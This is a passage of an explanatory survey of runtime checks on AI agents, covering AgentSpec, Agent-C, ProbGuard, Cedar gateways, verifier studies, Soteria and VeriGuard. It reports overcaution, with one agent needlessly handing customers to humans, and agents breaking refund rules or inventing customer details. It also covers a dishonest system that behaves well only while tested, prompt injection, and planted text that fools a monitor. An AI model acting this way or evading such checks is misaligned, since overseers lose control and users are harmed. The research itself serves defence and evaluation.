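The core could plausibly catch bad behaviour early, but it exists only as a design, and Arnold and Scheutz say that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a system will act ethically. The test scenarios have to resemble the situations the system will face. A test with a person crossing outside a crosswalk might have exposed the fault in Uber's software, but designers who overlooked such people when writing the software could easily have overlooked them in the tests.

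The defence against cheating is also weaker than it looks. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a dishonest system couldn't fake its answers, because a computer can easily generate an ethical problem together with its solution, but finding the solution is hard. But an honest system has to find the same solution, so problems hard enough to stop a dishonest system will also be too hard for some systems that behave well. A dishonest system also may not need to hide its abilities in every problem, since it only has to notice that the world is simulated and behave well until the test ends.

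Failing a good system matters because the core then shuts it down. If the core tests a robot every hour and wrongly fails it once in a thousand tests, the robot will stop needlessly about every six weeks. In a fleet of a thousand robots, that is about one needless shutdown an hour, possibly in the middle of a rescue. The designers would have to decide how many failures to require before a shutdown, and each extra test would leave a dangerous robot running for another hour.

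An override that acts late can still act in time. Auto GCAS deliberately waits until almost the last moment, which works because the point of no return can be calculated and the recovery takes seconds. Arnold and Scheutz's argument applies best to harms without such a point, such as a prejudice acquired in training or a firewall that gradually learns to admit harmful traffic. They accept a stop button as one form of backup, and a machine with an ethical core would still need one for dangers that arise between tests.

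## Language-model agents: rules checked at each tool call

A check on a software agent that sends emails and moves money has to run immediately before the action. An aircraft can still recover after it starts to dive, but an email has no effect until the agent sends it, and then nobody can take it back.

A language model only produces text. A language-model agent is a program that turns some of that text into actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe its decision loop in roughly these steps:

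1. The program gives the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund".
2. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments, the program extracts the call.
3. The program runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the prompt and returns to step 2.

If a reply contains no tool call, the program shows it to the user and the loop ends.

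The natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3. Before step 3, what the model writes has no outside effect except through what the user reads. A tool call also has a fixed format, so a check can, for example, compare a refund amount with a limit without interpreting the model's reasoning.

Writing rules into the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow them. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and the model tried to send it there. Agents can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, an attack called prompt injection.

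### A trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has three main clauses. Their example concerns an agent that can make bank transfers:

| Clause | In the bank rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `Transfer` | The agent is about to move money |
| Check | `!is_to_family_member` | The recipient is not a verified family member |
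| Enforce | `user_inspection` | The agent pauses and asks the user |

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to their son Bob. The model proposes a transfer, which triggers the rule. Bob is a family member, so the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. If the model instead picks a new colleague who is also called Bob, the condition is true and the user has to approve the payment. The rule therefore depends on the function `is_to_family_member`, which will accept both Bobs if it compares only first names.

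A rule can also take effect after a change in the agent's surroundings or when the agent finishes its task. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must be true. AgentSpec then has four possible interventions:

- It can stop the agent.
- It can ask the user whether to proceed.
- It can run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as increasing a car's following distance.
- It can tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it plan something else.

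The last of these is the least reliable, because it depends on the model that proposed the bad action.

Wang and colleagues tested 25 handwritten rules on 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. They flagged nothing in two categories, where the programs did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers, acting as the user, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they considered them harmless.

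In a simulated home, an agent without rules carried out 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in its worst category. With handwritten rules it carried out none in any category, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent. The zero is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. One rule, which allows pouring only onto things that may get wet, stopped 96 of the dangerous tasks.

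In a harder test, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the cases as examples, had it write rules, and tested those rules on the remaining cases. The rules stopped 87.26 percent of the risky code. For the household agent, the paper reports a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Precision normally means the share of blocked cases that were dangerous, and recall means the share of dangerous cases that the rules blocked. However, the paper also describes the 95.56 percent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would be recall, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4 percent of the dangerous cases or 29 percent.

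Some rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. A rule against deleting important configuration files protected only the files named in the examples. In driving tests, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one of those rules made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

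AgentSpec enforces rules but does not formally verify them. The conditions are ordinary Python functions, and nothing guarantees that they work as their names suggest, that two rules never conflict, or that the rules cover every dangerous action. Evaluating a rule's conditions is fast, taking one to three milliseconds in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds, and the rules are readable enough that a bank employee could probably understand the transfer rule without training.

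### Rules about the order of calls

Many policies depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a shop's agent may read an order only after it has identified the customer. Kamath and colleagues tried this policy with DynaGuard, a second language model that checks whether the agent is following written rules. In one test, the agent still disclosed an order's details to a customer it had not identified.

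Their own system, Agent-C, expresses such policies as formulas about the sequence of calls. A simplified version of the shop's rule is

$$\forall t\;\Big(\mathit{tool}_t=\mathit{read}\;\rightarrow\;\exists\,t'<t:\;\mathit{tool}_{t'}=\mathit{identify}\,\wedge\,\mathit{output}_{t'}=\mathit{owner}(\mathit{order}_t)\Big)$$

If the agent reads an order at step $t$, it must have identified a customer at some earlier step $t'$, and that customer must own the order. Without the ownership condition, customers could identify themselves honestly and then get the agent to read somebody else's order.

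Suppose the model's first call is to read an order. Agent-C handles it like this:

1. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and looks up who owns the order.
2. It translates the record into a formula $\tau$ and combines it with the rules $\Psi$.
3. An SMT solver determines whether $\tau \wedge \Psi$ can be satisfied, which means that the run could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. Here it cannot, because no later call can put an identification before step 1.
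4. Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. If the model now proposes to identify the customer by email, the formula can be satisfied and the call goes ahead.

With open models, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can back up to the start of a faulty part while the model is still writing and regenerate only that part. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't expose all of these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to request a whole new reply. In a test with a small open model, backing up reduced the text the model had to write by up to 54 percent. If the model uses up its allowed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt so that the model can try something else.

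Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation of the run could comply with the rules, so it can't force an agent to meet an obligation. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", opening a file is always acceptable because the agent may close it later. If the model tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the file stays open. Schneider's monitor had the same limitation and could not make a seller deliver.

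Kamath and colleagues prove by hand that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the rules, and that every run that ends without an error complies with them. The proof assumes that no other program changes the data while the agent is using it. If a second program reassigned an order between the check and the call, the agent could disclose the order to the wrong person. It is less of a problem if the solver runs out of time, because Agent-C then rejects the call.

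### What full conformance means

The group tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the rules. Utility is the share that followed the rules and also completed the task. These are the results for two leading models of 2025:

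| Model and setting | Conformance without / with Agent-C | Utility without / with | Harm in adversarial tasks without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% | 29.4% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% | 11.8% / 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% | 3.9% / 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% | 2.0% / 0% |

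The 100 percent figures are expected from the theorem, because the researchers measured conformance against the same rules that Agent-C enforces. They confirm that the program works as designed, but would be the same even if the rules were badly written. The harm figures are more independent, since the researchers listed the malicious calls for each adversarial task separately. Each setting had only 17 such tasks, so Claude's 29.4 percent is five tasks.

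The gains in utility are small, and some of them may come from how utility is defined. A completed task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way, so an agent could gain utility by breaking fewer rules, without completing more tasks.

The formula for the refund rule is looser than the policy it encodes. The policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card" in the customer's account, but the formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks this, a customer could direct a refund to someone else's card and conformance would still be 100 percent.

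Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, using the open model Qwen3-32B. In the shop tasks, conformance was 38 percent without any check, 84 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Utility was 26, 37 and 53 percent, respectively. But in the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C. The comparison depends on how well the group wrote its AgentSpec rules. Agent-C's extra checking and regeneration increased the average task time with this model from 333 to 480 seconds.

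Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also write Agent-C's rules from the English policy. In the shop tasks, the smallest Qwen model had 42 percent utility with both these rules and the handwritten ones. This is a much better result than the translations into PDDL, most of which changed the meaning, but it comes from a single policy document.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

Some dangers build up over several actions that are each harmless. For example, a household robot might turn on the stove, then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel. If a rule forbids leaving a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes, a check triggered only by a violation intervenes too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, earlier called Pro2Guard, that estimates the risk of a violation in advance.

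ProbGuard first reduces every situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the robot went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "in the kitchen, stove on" in 31 of 184 steps, a probability of about 17 percent. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard also assigns a small probability to transitions that are possible but absent from the records.

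Suppose the stove is on and the robot is outside. At each step, it has a 60 percent chance of returning in time and finishing safely, a 30 percent chance of staying outside, and a 10 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The probability $h$ that it eventually exceeds the limit satisfies

$$h = 0.1 + 0.3\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx 0.14$$

The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.86. If the designer has set a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes now, while the robot can still return. It can stop the robot or add a warning to the model's prompt. The probabilistic shields for learning agents also compared risks, but those risks were calculated as if the agent would make the safest choices from then on. ProbGuard bases its calculation on how the agent has behaved before.

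Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both interventions on simulated household tasks, with an agent that ran on the model GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

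Warning the model was a better compromise than stopping the agent. The agent completed almost as many tasks as under the most lenient stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs. But one run in seven was still unsafe, because the model could ignore the warning or respond badly to it. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented most of those unsafe runs but left the agent nearly useless.

The driving tests used ordinary self-driving software instead of a language model. The paper reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but these came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75 percent of safe scenarios. It avoided false alarms only at 0.3, where it gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, depending on the scenario, and 0.01 seconds is too short for a car to react.

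ProbGuard has a statistical theorem that bounds the error in its probability estimates, but the experiments used too few recorded runs for it to apply. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving models would need 185 to 1,016, even for a weaker version of the guarantee. The researchers used 30 for each model because, they say, they wanted to test whether the method was useful with little data. The household results show that it was of some use. The theorem also doesn't cover errors from leaving out an important fact, such as a pan of oil on the stove. Because the chain describes one agent's past behaviour, the designers would probably have to collect new runs whenever they changed the language model.

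### When the record lacks what the rule needs

Checking a rule about earlier events requires a record of those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues examined whether existing records of agent behaviour contain enough information for such checks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They replayed thousands of published runs from security benchmarks through temporal-logic monitors, without running any agent.

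They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action. The types were destroying data, turning off protection, moving money, sending information out and controlling devices. The first rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall a\,\big(\mathit{destructive}(a)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big)$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier step". On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on an agent that ran on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs. On STAC, a set of attacks that combine individually innocent calls, they flagged 71.8 percent.

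Temporal logic contributed little to most of these results. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "no deletion without approval" becomes "no deletion", and a list of forbidden words would have produced the same result. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97 percent of the successful attacks but also 79 percent of the harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money.

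On STAC, the group compared four monitors, including one whose algorithm researchers had proved correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. All four flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks, so a better monitor would not have helped. The proof guarantees that the monitor applies the formula correctly to its input, but approvals that nobody recorded are still missing from that input.

The results improved when the record contained useful information. For the banking tasks, the group replaced the general rule about money with one that flagged only payments to recipients not found in earlier account data. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent, while the share of attacks detected fell less, from 79 to 70 percent. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but runs by other models showed the same improvement.

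This rule relies on the agent's history, and an attacker may be able to write part of that history. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could often make an unknown recipient look familiar to the monitor. They changed the rule to accept a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attacks they tried without reducing detection or increasing false alarms. It would not protect against an attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup.

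The missing approvals are partly a result of how the benchmarks work. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where customers and agents converse, 52.5 percent of runs include a clear approval before the agent changes any data. The study's three attack benchmarks also don't record when each event happened, so the researchers could check rules with deadlines, such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent", only on logs they had written themselves. They propose twelve fields for every record, including the time, the source of the data, an approval number and the state before and after each action.

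A monitor also has to detect a violation early enough to prevent harm. On AgentDojo, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful call in 52 percent of successful attacks and only at that call in 18 percent. A gate could in principle have prevented both kinds of attack. But the study replayed old runs, so it could not test what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

### Cedar and the gates in commercial products

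Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering checks of this kind to all customers in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The check runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. It compares each call with the customer's policies, which can depend on the user's identity and the call's arguments (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). According to AWS's security blog, a gateway with a policy attached blocks everything by default, so forgetting a policy leaves the agent unable to act rather than unrestricted.

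The gateway is separate from the agent's own program, so the model can't switch off or rewrite the check. This provides the isolation that Schneider required of a monitor. However, the check covers only calls that go through the gateway. If an agent can also run code on a computer with its own internet connection, it may be able to reach the same services without the check.

Customers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers verified its core by modeling the decision engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proving important properties of the model. One such property, according to CNCF, the software foundation that now hosts Cedar, is that a policy forbidding an action always overrides one that allows it.

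Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which the developers did not prove correct. They test it by sending large numbers of random requests to both versions and comparing the answers. They had practical reasons not to run the Lean version, including Lean's lack of useful libraries and the small number of programmers who know it. This arrangement is weaker than the chain of proofs from model to machine code for the robot in the corridor, but it is probably much easier to maintain.

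Cedar's design also lets an SMT solver answer questions about a whole set of policies, such as whether they could ever allow an outsider to issue a refund. AWS says its analysis tool is sound, so a "no" covers every possible request, and complete, so a "yes" always comes with a real case. The translation from policies to logic could contain mistakes that are hard to find by testing, so *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a Lean framework for building such analyses together with proofs that they are correct.

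All these proofs cover Cedar itself, not the policies customers write in it. If a manager wants a refund limit of $100 but types 1,000, the engine will enforce the limit as written and allow a $900 refund. AWS lets customers describe a policy in English, drafts it in Cedar and warns them if it is too permissive, too restrictive or contains a condition that can never be true. That should catch some translation errors, but software can't check whether the limit is the one the manager intended.

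Google has released a similar tool, based on the SMT solver Z3, for another policy language, CEL. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) argues that testing is too weak for policies written by AI agents, because an agent can write a policy that passes the existing tests but gets other cases wrong. The rule that o1 wrote about configuration files failed in a similar way. A proof avoids this problem only if someone has specified the right property to prove.

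Cedar evaluates each request separately and always gives the same answer to the same request. This makes it easy to analyse, but an agent with a limit of $100 per refund could issue ten refunds of $90. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions, as InfoQ (2026) reports. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists uses such as enforcing the order of steps, limiting total spending in a session and requiring a person's approval for expensive actions. Agent-C had addressed the order of steps in research less than a year earlier. Kekatos and colleagues' finding also applies to these rules. If a manager approves a refund by telephone and nobody records the approval, a rule requiring it will block the refund.

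Oracle proposes a similar design for managing cloud computers. In its example, an agent needs an approved change request to delete a machine used in production. Oracle points out that the result depends on the check receiving accurate facts. If somebody forgot to label a machine as "production", the rule would let the agent delete it without one.

### Using a model to approve actions

Written rules work well for checking amounts, names and the order of calls, but they can't detect dangerous advice in an email. R-Judge, another benchmark that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, consists largely of such cases, and their five rules flagged only 24 percent of its unsafe records.

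Products therefore combine rules with checks on content. In June 2026, AWS added its Guardrails to the gateway. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), they examine each tool's inputs and outputs and can block prompt injection and the exposure of sensitive data.

A language model can also approve or reject every action, as DynaGuard did in the Agent-C experiments. It can apply a policy written in plain English, so nobody has to translate the policy into logic, but it gives no guarantee. In the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard raised conformance from 38 to 77 percent but cut utility from 26 to 10 percent. In the adversarial shop tasks, harm was slightly higher with DynaGuard (20 percent) than without it (14 percent), a difference of about one task out of 17. DynaGuard is a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.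 For a rule as simple as "identify the customer first", a formula is safer.

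## Language-model agents: verified plans and whether blocked tasks get finished

A check that blocks a wrong refund protects the airline, but the agent still has to handle the traveller's request correctly, and a count of blocked actions doesn't show whether it did. In one simulated conversation, a traveller asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund it in full, saying they booked it 10 hours ago. The agent starts the refund, but a checker blocks it because the record shows a basic ticket, more than 24 hours old and without insurance, which the airline doesn't refund. The agent explains the rule, keeps to it when the traveller insists, and passes the case to a human, which is the right outcome. It could also have retried the refund until it ran out of turns, or broken a different rule to satisfy the traveller.

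The conversation comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who measured what happens to whole tasks when a check intervenes.

### Counting tasks finished safely

For each task $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if the agent leaves the company's records in the correct final state and 0 if it doesn't. Let $V_i$ be 1 if it broke a rule at any point. Over $n$ tasks, the safe success rate is

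$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1-V_i)$$

An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60 has a safe success rate of 45 percent. Kamath and colleagues used the same measure for Agent-C and called it "utility".

Sah and colleagues ran the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In one design, the agent acted without a check. In two others, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier, which approved or rejected each action. One verifier had only general guidance, and the other also had the company's rules. A rejected action went back to the agent with a reason. After three rejections in a row, the program carried out the last rejected action anyway.

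| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed / completed safely | Verifier with rules: completed / completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

In the study, verifiers intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5 percent in most settings. After an intervention, agents completed anywhere from almost none to 21 percent of tasks. The designs with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Sah and colleagues call this extra processing the "verifier tax", while Dantas and colleagues use the phrase for the gap between blocking bad actions and finishing tasks safely.

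Scores were low mainly because agents made up customer details instead of obtaining them. A task could therefore end with the right records and still count as unsafe.

### Did blocking cause the failures?

Dantas and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that agents look for other unsafe routes when a check blocks the first one. The table gives little support for this, because safe success was just as close to zero without a verifier. For GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, safe success rose from 0.7 to 4.7 percent when the verifier had the rules.

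Blocks also reduced task completion less than the recovery figures suggest. Agents completed 18.7 percent of tasks in runs where the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3 percent in runs with neither problem. Completion fell to 13.1 percent with tool errors alone and 7.7 percent with both. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop comes from only three safety rejections.

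The 94 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's shop tasks, where nearly every completed task contained a violation. A violation could get through only if the verifier approved it or the agent reached the limit of three rejections, and agents reached that limit in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. The verifier must therefore have approved most of the violations that the researchers' audit later found. The 94 percent probably covers only the kinds of violation the verifier could detect.

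In a separate test on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate by only two percentage points, and raising it to 80 added nothing more. Sah and colleagues suggest a program that rejects any customer or order number that no earlier lookup returned. For payment recipients, Kekatos and colleagues used a similar rule, which needs no judgement from a language model.

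### A plan that software can check before the first call

Another approach is to find a plan that obeys the rules before the agent acts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a plan and a program verifier checks it before the agent calls any tools.

The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a kind of flowchart. Its states are stages of the task, its transitions are tool calls, and a guard is a condition that must be true for the agent to take a transition. Take the request "Cancel reservation RES123" under two rules: the agent must first confirm that the traveller hasn't flown any of the flights, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. (The airline's full policy has exceptions, such as for business class.) The model's first plan is

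| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | "Cancel" if 24 hours or less, otherwise "Not permitted" |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan looks sensible but never checks whether the traveller has already flown.

Soteria translates the plan into a program for Dafny, a verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. Let $\Sigma(s)$ stand for everything known about the data when the plan reaches state $s$, such as "the reservation exists and the booking is at most 24 hours old". Dafny then checks three properties:

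1. **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a precondition $P$, such as "the refund amount is positive". For every call with guard $g$, Dafny must prove $\Sigma(s)\wedge g\Rightarrow P$.
2. **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true: $\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n$.
3. **Policy.** Every path through the plan must obey every rule.

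The plan passes the progress check at its branch, because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. It fails the policy check. The rule about flown flights is

$$\forall c\in\mathit{Cancel}\;\;\exists c'\in\mathit{NoFlown}:\;\; c'\prec c\;\wedge\;\mathit{id}(c')=\mathit{id}(c)\;\wedge\;\mathit{result}(c')=\mathit{true}$$

It means that before every cancellation $c$ there must be a check $c'$ confirming that no flight on the same reservation has been flown. To test this, Soteria's translation keeps a log of the calls on each path. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The path to "Not permitted" contains no cancellation, so it obeys the rule.

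Soteria returns the failed rule to the model, which repairs the plan by adding a check after the lookup. The check needs a tool call and a branch that cancels when the result is "true" and stops otherwise. Without the branch, Dafny can't prove the rule, because the tool's result isn't known when the plan is verified.

Unlike a gate on each call, such as Agent-C, Soteria can check actions the agent hasn't reached yet. For example, one rule for file-handling tasks requires the agent to read back every file it writes. Soteria can reject a plan if any successful path writes a file without reading it back.

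Long plans are harder to get right, so the model can build them from sub-plans that Dafny has verified in advance, which cover common procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The larger plan relies only on what each sub-plan requires and guarantees. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built with sub-plans passed all the checks within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 built without them.

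The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state. The plans also can't contain loops that return to an earlier state.

### When the agent departs from the plan

The agent that carries out the plan is still a language model and might not follow it. A monitor therefore checks every call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. Agent-C does the same but needs a solver, while this monitor doesn't, so it adds almost no delay.

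If the agent tries to cancel RES123 right after looking it up, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message giving the missing step. The agent also has a simplified flowchart of the remaining steps, which Soteria updates after each result. For instance, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch that leads to a cancellation.

The agent may depart from the plan as long as it obeys the rules. If the traveller also asks about a second reservation, the agent can look it up even though that lookup isn't in the plan. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it would block this harmless lookup.

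Soteria also falls back on the monitor when proofs are incomplete. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the unproved rules.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that here involved files, documents and a computer terminal. They compared it with an agent without a check and with three kinds of monitor, including AgentSpec. Soteria's conformance was 100 percent everywhere, and no alternative exceeded 93 percent. The table gives the safe success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's:

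| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% / 60% | 20% / 35% | 2% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% / 62% | 39% / 46% | 2% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% / 70% | 32% / 56% | 5% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% / 88% | 47% / 90% | 12% / 19% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The full conformance follows from the design, as it does for Agent-C, which was not one of the alternatives.

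The increase in safe success is more informative, though it isn't mainly due to the proofs. When the group added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, the results were:

| Design | GPT-5.4-mini: completed / safely | Gemini 3 Flash: completed / safely |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 54% / 44% | 58% / 32% |
| With verification | 56% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| With sub-plans | 54% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
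| With the monitor | 60% / 100% of these safe | 62% / 100% of these safe |

Verification alone raised safe success by two points for one model and not at all for the other. The monitor made the largest difference, mostly because tasks the agent had been completing unsafely now counted as safe.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the plan seems to have mattered more. On the shop tasks, it completed 53.5 percent without any check (including unsafe completions) and 90.4 percent with Soteria. Without a plan, it often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when, so the gain came largely from reducing excessive caution, not from recovery after a block.

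Soteria's results on Toolathlon were less favourable. Without a check, Opus completed 30.2 percent of the tasks, although it broke rules in more than half of them. It completed only 18.6 percent with Soteria. Soteria's airline advantage with GPT-5.4-mini is also uncertain. Over five runs with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent safe success and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

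With Opus, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 without a check to about $0.80, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where tasks need only one plan, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Explaining a block to the agent

A test of VeriGuard gives more direct evidence about what an agent needs after a block, because it varied the response to a violation and kept the model and tasks the same. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, verify the policy in advance instead of each plan. A user might write that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model turns this into a short Python function that allows or refuses an action, together with conditions describing what the function must do. The system asks about ambiguities, tests the function, and uses a program verifier called Nagini to prove

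$$\{C_{\mathrm{pre}}\}\;p\;\{C_{\mathrm{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions $C_{\mathrm{pre}}$ are true when the function $p$ starts, the conditions $C_{\mathrm{post}}$ are true when it finishes. VeriGuard then runs the function before each of the agent's actions.

The proof doesn't cover the function's input. Another language model extracts the facts, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's text. If it overlooks one address, the verified function may approve an email to an outsider.

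Miculicich and colleagues tried five responses on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call, with no reply | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
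| Explain it and also stop the call | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation made the agent much more likely to finish its tasks, and blocking the call kept it safe. With both, it completed about as many tasks as it did without an attack (61.7 percent). Warnings alone had shown the same weakness in ProbGuard's household tests.

The formal proof added little measurable benefit on this benchmark. VeriGuard's earlier steps had already reduced attack success to zero before the verifier was added. A language model that judged each action against the policy also stopped every attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the agent then completed only 40.2 percent of its tasks.

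### Why the findings differ

Safe success reached 90 percent in the Soteria study but was near zero in the verifier-tax study. Most of that difference existed even without safety checks. On airline tasks with no check, the four models in the Soteria study safely completed 28 to 52 percent, while the two in the verifier-tax study safely completed less than 1 percent. The Soteria study's stronger models are probably part of the reason.

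The studies also counted different things as violations. Sah and colleagues required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible change. Soteria's rules cover only what appears in the record of tool calls, and none of the rule categories it lists includes confirmation. An agent that cancelled a flight without asking for confirmation could therefore be unsafe under Sah and colleagues' criteria but fully conformant under Soteria's.

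The studies also used different checks. In the first, the check was a small language model, which approved most of the violations, whereas Soteria's monitor applies a formula and always detects a missing call. After a block, agents in both studies received a reason, but only Soteria's also had a list of remaining steps. VeriGuard's results show that explaining a block helps more than blocking silently, but they don't show how much a verified plan adds to an explanation.

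Model size is unlikely to be the only factor. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) also checks an agent's work as it goes and sends the model an explanation after a violation. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, this raised the open model Qwen3-30B's task completion from 32 to 87 percent without further training. If the model still breaks the rules after five corrections, the system gives no answer.

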